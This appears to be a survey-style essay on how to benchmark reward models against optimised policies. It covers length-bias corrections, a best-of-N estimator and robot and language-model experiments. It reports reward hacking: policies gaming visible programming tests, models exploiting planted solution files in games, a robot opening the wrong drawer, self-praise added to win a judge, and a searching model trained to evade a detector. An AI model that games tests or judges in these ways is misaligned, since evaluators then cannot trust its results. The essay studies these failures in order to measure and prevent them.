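The best results come from methods that separate length from quality during reward model training, several of which Lamparth and colleagues describe. *Loose Lips Sink Ships* (Shen and colleagues, 2023) trains a small additional model to absorb the length bias, then discards that model before PPO. Human judges preferred the resulting policy to the uncorrected one 57.5% of the time, counting ties as half, and its answers were shorter in all six configurations. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao and colleagues, 2026) fits a curve between length and reward and trains the reward model not to follow it. The length-adjusted win rate rose in all seven reported settings, which covered best-of-N, DPO, GRPO and a DPO variant.

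ODIN (Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the reward model two outputs, one for length and one for quality, and trains the policy on the quality output alone. At equal response length, its policies scored higher than those trained on an ordinary reward model. Two other groups could not reproduce the advantage, although one compared policies at different lengths and the other's training run may have failed.

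Bu and colleagues kept the length output but let its weight depend on the prompt, so the reward model could still favour long answers where the prompt called for them. The resulting policy gave shorter answers than the uncorrected one, but the judge preferred it in 37% of comparisons and the uncorrected one in 28%. Their data-balancing experiment suppressed length for all prompts and made the policy worse. Together, these results support the view that length is useful for some prompts.

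A correction is safer when its target is almost never useful. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) describes a model that learned to lengthen its reasoning on hard questions by repeating itself. A penalty on repeated token sequences made the reasoning shorter and improved results on other tasks, though the comparison used only one run with the penalty and one without. By contrast, Lamparth and colleagues cite evidence that penalising length throughout training can make a reasoning model's chain of thought collapse, since some of the extra steps help the model find the answer.

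Other reports of success lack the measurements needed to judge them. In *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025), answers lengthened rapidly without a length penalty, while the reasoning before them stayed about the same length. With the penalty, both lengthened moderately. The penalty therefore controlled length, but the comparison does not include accuracy.

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) describes a reward model that compresses each response into a representation meant to keep only information relevant to preferences, without naming a specific feature to correct. Responses that exploit the reward model tend to lie far from ordinary ones in this representation, so the method penalises policies whose responses drift from the usual distribution. The paper reports less reward hacking during reinforcement learning. But unusual responses are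 not always bad, so a tester would still need to measure true reward and individual features in the trained policy's responses.

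## How can a benchmark test reward models on optimised policies?

A benchmark can optimise policies against each reward model in the same way and then measure the resulting responses. Lamparth and colleagues want such a benchmark to use more than one reference policy and to report true return, drift in untargeted features and the size of the scores. They found no existing protocol that does all of this. Recent experiments do parts of it. Some of the clearest experiments come from robotics, where a simulator records what the policy did.

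### The procedure

1. Choose the prompts and at least two reference policies of different origin, such as models from two companies. The same reward model can improve one policy and harm another.
2. Optimise each reference policy against each reward model at several strengths, keeping all other settings the same. Where the true reward is available during training, also optimise a policy against that, to see what the training method can achieve.
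3. Label the resulting responses afresh, using a source of true reward that is independent of the reward models. Labels from an older test set do not cover these responses.
4. Measure a stated panel of features on the same responses. Lamparth and colleagues suggest at least length, expressed confidence and sycophancy. Formatting and hedging phrases are other candidates.
5. For each combination of reward model, reference policy and strength, report the true return, the drift in each feature, the standard deviation of the reward scores and the uncertainty of every estimate.

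The tester can evaluate a bias correction by running the procedure on the original and corrected reward models and taking the difference between the results. The tester should report results for each reference policy, not only the average, because a gain with one policy can hide a loss with another. Testing several optimisation strengths is also useful because a reward model that performs best after mild optimisation may do worse than others after further optimisation.

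### Estimating best-of-n from one pool of responses

Best-of-N is the simplest way to carry out the second step, and one pool of responses can cover many strengths. The tester draws M responses to each prompt from the reference policy, scores them with the reward model and labels their true reward. To estimate the true return of best-of-n, for any n up to M, the tester ranks the responses by proxy score from the lowest and gives the response at rank i the weight

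C(i−1, n−1)/C(M, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The estimate is the weighted sum of the true rewards.

The formula averages over all C(M, n) groups of n responses that can be drawn from the pool. The response at rank i ranks highest in C(i−1, n−1) of these groups, since the other n − 1 members must all rank below it. Each group is a valid best-of-n sample, so the average is unbiased.

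With M = 4 and n = 2, there are six pairs. The lowest-ranked response wins none of them, and the others win one, two and three. The table applies the formula to four invented true rewards.

| Rank by proxy score | True reward | Weight, n = 1 | Weight, n = 2 | Weight, n = 3 | Weight, n = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 0.2 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1/4 | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 1/4 | 2/6 | 1/4 | 0 |
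| 4 (highest) | 0.3 | 1/4 | 3/6 | 3/4 | 1 |
| **Estimated true return** | | 0.475 | 0.533 | 0.450 | 0.300 |

For n = 2 the sum is (0.5 + 2 × 0.9 + 3 × 0.3)/6 = 0.533. The estimates rise and then fall as n grows, which is overoptimisation on a single prompt. A benchmark would average them over hundreds of prompts.

*WebGPT* (2021), which trained a language model to answer questions with the help of a web browser, introduced this estimator. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) uses it with a proxy that ranks the answers and a gold model that supplies the true reward, and points out that simply repeating best-of-n wastes answers because each value of n needs new ones. For large pools, *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) gives an equivalent form of the weight that avoids enormous numbers:

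[n/(M − n + 1)] · (i−1)/M · (i−2)/(M−1) · … · (i−n+1)/(M−n+2).

The labels are attached to the responses, so a tester can use the same labels to compare any set of reward models. Replacing the true reward with a feature such as length gives that feature's average under best-of-n, which shows how far the feature drifts.

The formula assumes that no two scores tie, which fails if a judge marks answers from 1 to 5. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) derives the weights for that case. If a share F⁻ of the reference policy's responses score below a given response and a share F score no higher than it, best-of-n multiplies its probability by

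(Fⁿ − (F⁻)ⁿ)/(F − F⁻).

If half of the responses score lower and 30% have the same score, the factor for n = 2 is (0.64 − 0.25)/0.3 = 1.3. The factor cannot exceed n, which keeps the estimates stable but limits what best-of-n can reveal. In the earlier four-response example, the policy optimised at β = 0.5 gave D, the bad response, 976 times as often as the reference policy, whereas best-of-16 could make it at most 16 times as common.

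*Whether or Where?* (2026) proves that the true return of best-of-N equals the average true reward at each percentile u of the proxy score, weighted by N·u^(N−1). Since only the ranking of the proxy scores matters, the benchmark has to report their size separately.

### Best-of-N or short reinforcement learning runs?

Suppose a benchmark compares ten reward models with two reference policies, 500 prompts and 64 responses per prompt. Best-of-N needs 64,000 responses, each with a label. An eleventh reward model has to score the same 64,000 responses but needs no new labels. With reinforcement learning and four random seeds, the same comparison takes 80 training runs, and each run produces its own responses. Labelling 1,000 responses at each of three points in every run takes 240,000 labels, and each further reward model adds eight runs and 24,000 labels.

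If people supply the labels, even 64,000 may be too many. A tester comparing a corrected reward model with the original can instead label only the responses that the two models select from the full pool. Prompts where both models select the same response contribute nothing to ΔJ and need no label. This saves money but provides no estimates for smaller n.

Best-of-N takes little compute because it optimises weakly. At N = 64, the KL divergence from the reference policy is only about 3.2. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* reports that, in settings such as summarisation, reinforcement learning typically reached a divergence of around 10 before the true objective began to fall. Best-of-N would need about 60,000 samples per prompt to reach that divergence. A response that the reference policy gives one time in a thousand appears in only 6% of pools of 64 samples. Best-of-64 would therefore usually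 miss a flaw that a trained policy might find and repeat.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) uses a larger N than most best-of-N tests, up to 405, with a divergence of 5 on 1,000 prompts. Of the three reward models compared, an ordinary Bradley–Terry model gave its own selections the highest proxy scores, but the gold model scored those selections lowest.

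Reinforcement learning is closer to how developers use reward models, and it can produce responses that no practical pool contains. The result also depends on the training settings and the random seed. *EnGRICH* (2026) controls for most of this. It trains Qwen3-4B-Instruct separately against four frozen reward models, using the same settings, and tests the policies with evaluators that played no part in training. These reward models only compare pairs of responses, so the policy's responses to each prompt compete in a double-elimination tournament. The winner gets a reward of 1 and the last-placed response gets 0. This fixed range makes the comparison fairer but removes any effect of score size. The study also uses only one starting policy, so it cannot show whether the four reward models would rank in the same order with another.

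A benchmark could run best-of-N on every reward model, then do short reinforcement learning runs with only the most promising ones. It should also train with a few that best-of-N ranked lower, because the best-of-16 leaders in the RewardBench 2 experiment improved the policy little under PPO. If a KL penalty acts like early stopping, as it did for Gao and colleagues, testers can save some runs by measuring each policy at several points during training instead of retraining it with several KL coefficients.

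### Where the true reward comes from

Every source of true reward has errors, and they matter most when optimisation makes the affected responses more common.

Checkable answers can be graded easily and consistently, but they cover only tasks with a definite result, and a policy can pass the check in an unintended way. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing*, Beigi and colleagues trained models on programming tasks with visible tests. With ordinary PPO, the share of Llama 3.1 8B's answers that GPT-4 classified as gaming those tests rose from 3.8% to 56.9%. The share that passed separate, hidden tests also rose, from 31.6% to 37.1%, so a benchmark that reported only the hidden tests would have recorded an improvement.

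Human labels are the most direct evidence of what people want, but they are slow and expensive to collect, and experts can disagree persistently. Raters may also share the reward model's biases, such as a preference for confident answers. Raters who check facts against sources are less prone to these biases than raters who give an overall impression.

A gold model can label millions of responses. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, its scores were correct by definition, because the proxies were trained on its labels. Such an experiment measures how far a proxy departs from the gold model, which may differ from how far it departs from human preference. Outside a synthetic experiment, the gold model is another imperfect proxy. *WebGPT* estimated human preference with a second reward model, trained on a separate part of the data. This model predicted human preference well for best-of-n sampling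 with n up to 64, but the researchers expected its estimates to be too high for much larger n, because optimisation would eventually exploit its errors as well. Testers can check for this by having people label a small sample at each optimisation strength and comparing the gap between human and gold scores across strengths.

Simulator state gives exact facts, such as which drawer a robot opened, and is never given to the reward model. These facts cover only the outcomes that the tester chose to record, and behaviour in a simulator may not carry over to a physical machine.

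Testers can also plant a flaw whose exploitation is easy to detect. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, hid files with solutions, buggy source code and opponents' instructions in text-based games. Software detects when a model uses one of them, so no human or language model has to judge the transcript. The researchers tested 12 language models as players, not reward models, and found that how often a model exploited one flaw did not predict how often it exploited another. One model read its opponent's instructions in 60% of trials but altered them in under 6%. A low exploitation rate on planted flaws is therefore weak evidence about how often a model will exploit other flaws.

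### Robots that opened the wrong drawer

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CRITICHACK*, followed most of the procedure with a simulated robot arm that had to open the middle drawer. The reward model, Robometer, estimates the probability of success from eight camera images and the instruction. The simulator recorded which drawers moved and how far. The starting policy succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the upper drawer instead in 14.1%. The researchers then trained this policy with PPO against several rewards, with three to five training runs for each reward.

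| Reward used in training | Change in success (points) | Change in wrong-drawer failures (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B, a second reward model | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Task completion, from the simulator | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Two common checks would have approved Robometer. Success rose during training, and the reward model appeared accurate. A random success outscored a random failure 85.0% of the time on the starting policy's attempts. Against wrong-drawer failures alone, however, the figure was 53.9%, barely better than chance. The overall figure is a weighted average, and only 17% of the failures involved the wrong drawer:

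0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 = 0.850.

Most failures made little progress and were easy to recognise, so they dominated the test.

The exact solution explains why the wrong-drawer failures multiplied. Under weak optimisation, an outcome becomes more common if its average score exceeds the average of the attempts it can replace. Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 for all attempts. Wrong-drawer failures therefore became more common along with successes, even though they scored slightly lower, and both replaced ordinary failures.

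Luo and colleagues turned this into a check before training. The tester labels and scores between 120 and 512 attempts by the starting policy, then compares the averages. A single training run uses 5,040 attempts. The predictions held in all nine of their studies, and they made seven of them before training. In a second task, the robot had to stack a red cube and could pick up a decoy. The check predicted trouble in one of three arrangements. Training raised the share of attempts that stacked the decoy from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and reduced it to zero in the other two.

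The check uses responses from the reference policy, so it does not conflict with the insufficiency theorem. It requires the tester to name the harmful outcome in advance and to know which attempts it competes with, and it predicts the direction of a change but not its size. When the researchers reweighted the starting policy's attempts to match the gain in reward from training, they correctly predicted the direction of every significant change, but full training also created behaviour the starting policy had not shown. In a restricted version, where the policy could choose only among 24 fixed patterns of random noise, the predicted and measured changes in wrong-object failures had a rank correlation of 0.89.

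The experiment also tested a correction on the resulting policies. After each attempt, the researchers reset every object not mentioned in the instruction to its original position in the simulator, then rendered the images again and scored them. Training on this reward raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9.

In tests on a physical robot, with 120 trials per condition, the starting policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of trials. The rate was 24.2% after training on Robometer, 10.0% after training on task completion and 10.8% after training on the corrected reward. The hardware trials covered only the drawer task.

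### A fixed judge can miss a larger share of failures

A policy can become harder to judge even if nobody optimises it against the judge. In *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures*, Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a simulated robot place a cube in a tray. After each round, they refitted the policy to the attempts that the simulator had confirmed as successful. A vision-language model also judged each attempt from one camera image, but its verdicts did not affect training. One kind of failure was a hover, in which the robot still held the cube above the tray floor.

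| Average over 20 runs | Without learning | With learning |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 66.8% | 97.0% |
| Hovers, share of all attempts | 15.9% | 1.8% |
| Hovers that the judge accepted, share of all attempts | 5.0% | 0.9% |
| Hovers that the judge accepted, share of hovers | 31.1% | 50.0% |

The judge missed fewer hovers in total because there were fewer to miss, but it missed a larger share of those that remained. The share of hovers below the rim of the tray, where the rim can hide the gap under the cube, rose from 31.3% to 52.6%. In a separate test with 160 images of hovers above the rim and 160 of hovers below it, the judge accepted none of those above and 148 of those below.

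An earlier audit of the judge missed the problem. The audit's hovers for this task and camera were all above the rim. The judge accepted none of the audit's failures, so the researchers classified the setting as having no blind spot.

Selecting successful attempts explains only part of the shift. The judge's acceptance of hovers also rose, to 41.4%, under a control policy refitted to all attempts, successful or not. The learning policy produced only 175 hovers across the 20 runs, so its 50.0% acceptance rate is imprecise, but the 95% interval for the increase (9.7 to 28.1 points) excludes zero.

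A judge's accuracy on the reference policy's responses does not guarantee its accuracy on the optimised policy's, so testers need to check the judge again at each optimisation strength. Guan and colleagues recommend reporting missed failures both as a share of all attempts and as a share of failures, along with the kinds of failure the audit covered. Users can see from the first figure how often the judge will miss an error, and developers can see from the second whether the judge still works.

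### Planting a known bias in a judge

With real reward models, testers rarely know which biases are present. Wang and colleagues avoid this problem in CHERRL, their test environment for rubric-based training. One language model grades each response against the rubric, which gives the clean score. A second detects a chosen feature and returns 1 if it is present and 0 if not. The policy trains on

clean score + 0.5 × (feature present).

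The gap between this reward and the clean score shows how much the policy exploits the planted bias. The researchers tried four features, which were particular words, a fixed format, phrases of blessing, and self-praise. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on instruction-following and medical prompts, making eight combinations of feature and prompt type.

Six of the eight runs led to reward hacking. The researchers dated its onset to the first training step at which both the gap and the share of high-scoring responses with the feature passed a threshold. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the most common result. Onset ranged from step 68, for blessings in medical answers, to step 478, for self-praise in instruction following. Hacking began sooner when the feature tended to accompany good answers early in training. In the two runs without hacking, the feature was probably too rare for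 the policy to discover in the time available. A short training run can therefore miss a bias that a longer one would expose.

Hacking made the policies somewhat less capable. The original model scored 42.8 on HealthBench. Training on the clean score raised this to 47.4, while training with a planted bias towards self-praise lowered it to 36.1. The clean score still comes from a language model, which has its own biases. Training on it slightly lowered results on a separate writing test, from 4.5 to 4.4 or 4.1 depending on the prompts.

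Planted biases could also test corrections. A developer could add a length bonus of known size, apply a correction without using that size, optimise a policy against the corrected score, and compare the policy with one trained on the clean score. A correction that fails this test is unlikely to work on a real reward model. One that passes may still fail there, because real biases overlap with one another and with quality, which makes them harder to remove. Wang and colleagues planted only one bias at a time and used mainly one small policy, so their onset times may not apply to larger models.

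### Searching for misjudged responses

A tester can also search directly for a reward model's mistakes before policy optimisation exposes them. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) describes REFORM, which uses the reward model's own scores to guide a language model towards responses whose scores contradict their quality. REFORM then adds these responses, correctly labelled, to the training data. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing*, one model learns to earn high scores from a frozen reward model, while a second learns to detect undeserved scores from the reward model's internal state. The second model's output is later used to reduce the reward for suspicious responses.

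These searches can find rare errors that a pool of 64 responses would miss, and they don't need a list of suspected features. The errors they find may differ from those an ordinary policy would exploit, for several reasons. REFORM also looks for good responses with low scores, which training makes less common. To find bad responses with high scores, it starts from a model trained on reversed preferences, which writes things that the reference policy might almost never write. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing*, the searching model gets extra reward for escaping detection, which ordinary training doesn't provide.

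A search therefore shows that an error exists, but not how often a trained policy will exploit it. Testers can add what they find to the panel of features, then measure those features in normally trained policies. Some errors seem to carry over between tasks. Beigi and colleagues report that a searching model trained only to cheat on programming tests also became 22.5% more sycophantic, although its reward did not encourage this. This is another reason to measure features that appear unrelated to the task.

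### Cost, dependence on the policy and age

One objection to such benchmarks is that they cost too much. A fixed benchmark needs only one score per response, so anyone can run it in an afternoon. A best-of-N pool narrows the gap because the organisation that builds it pays for the labels only once. PPE already does this with sets of 32 checked responses per prompt. Using checkable tasks lowers the cost further, but excludes the open-ended requests for which developers most need reward models.

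A second difficulty is that the results apply to particular reference policies, and two policies cannot represent all others. Comparing two is mainly useful for showing when a result may not transfer to a developer's own policy, as when a reward model does well with one and badly with the other. If both results agree, the evidence that they will transfer is better but still limited. Publishing the code and prompts along with the scores lets developers get the result they need by repeating the test on their own policy.

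Such benchmarks also go out of date quickly. New language models make different mistakes, so a pool of responses from last year's model gradually becomes an ordinary audit set. Publishing the responses speeds this up, because developers can train reward models on them. The organisers can keep some prompts private and replace the reference policies on a schedule. When they replace the policies, they should run a few old reward models on the new ones, so that readers can tell whether a change in scores comes from the reward models or from the benchmark.

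Lamparth and colleagues add that benchmark organisers cannot solve this alone, because they can measure drift only in features that somebody has listed, and the developers of a correction know best which features it might affect. Those developers also need a shared benchmark, with the same policies and labels, to compare their results with those of others.
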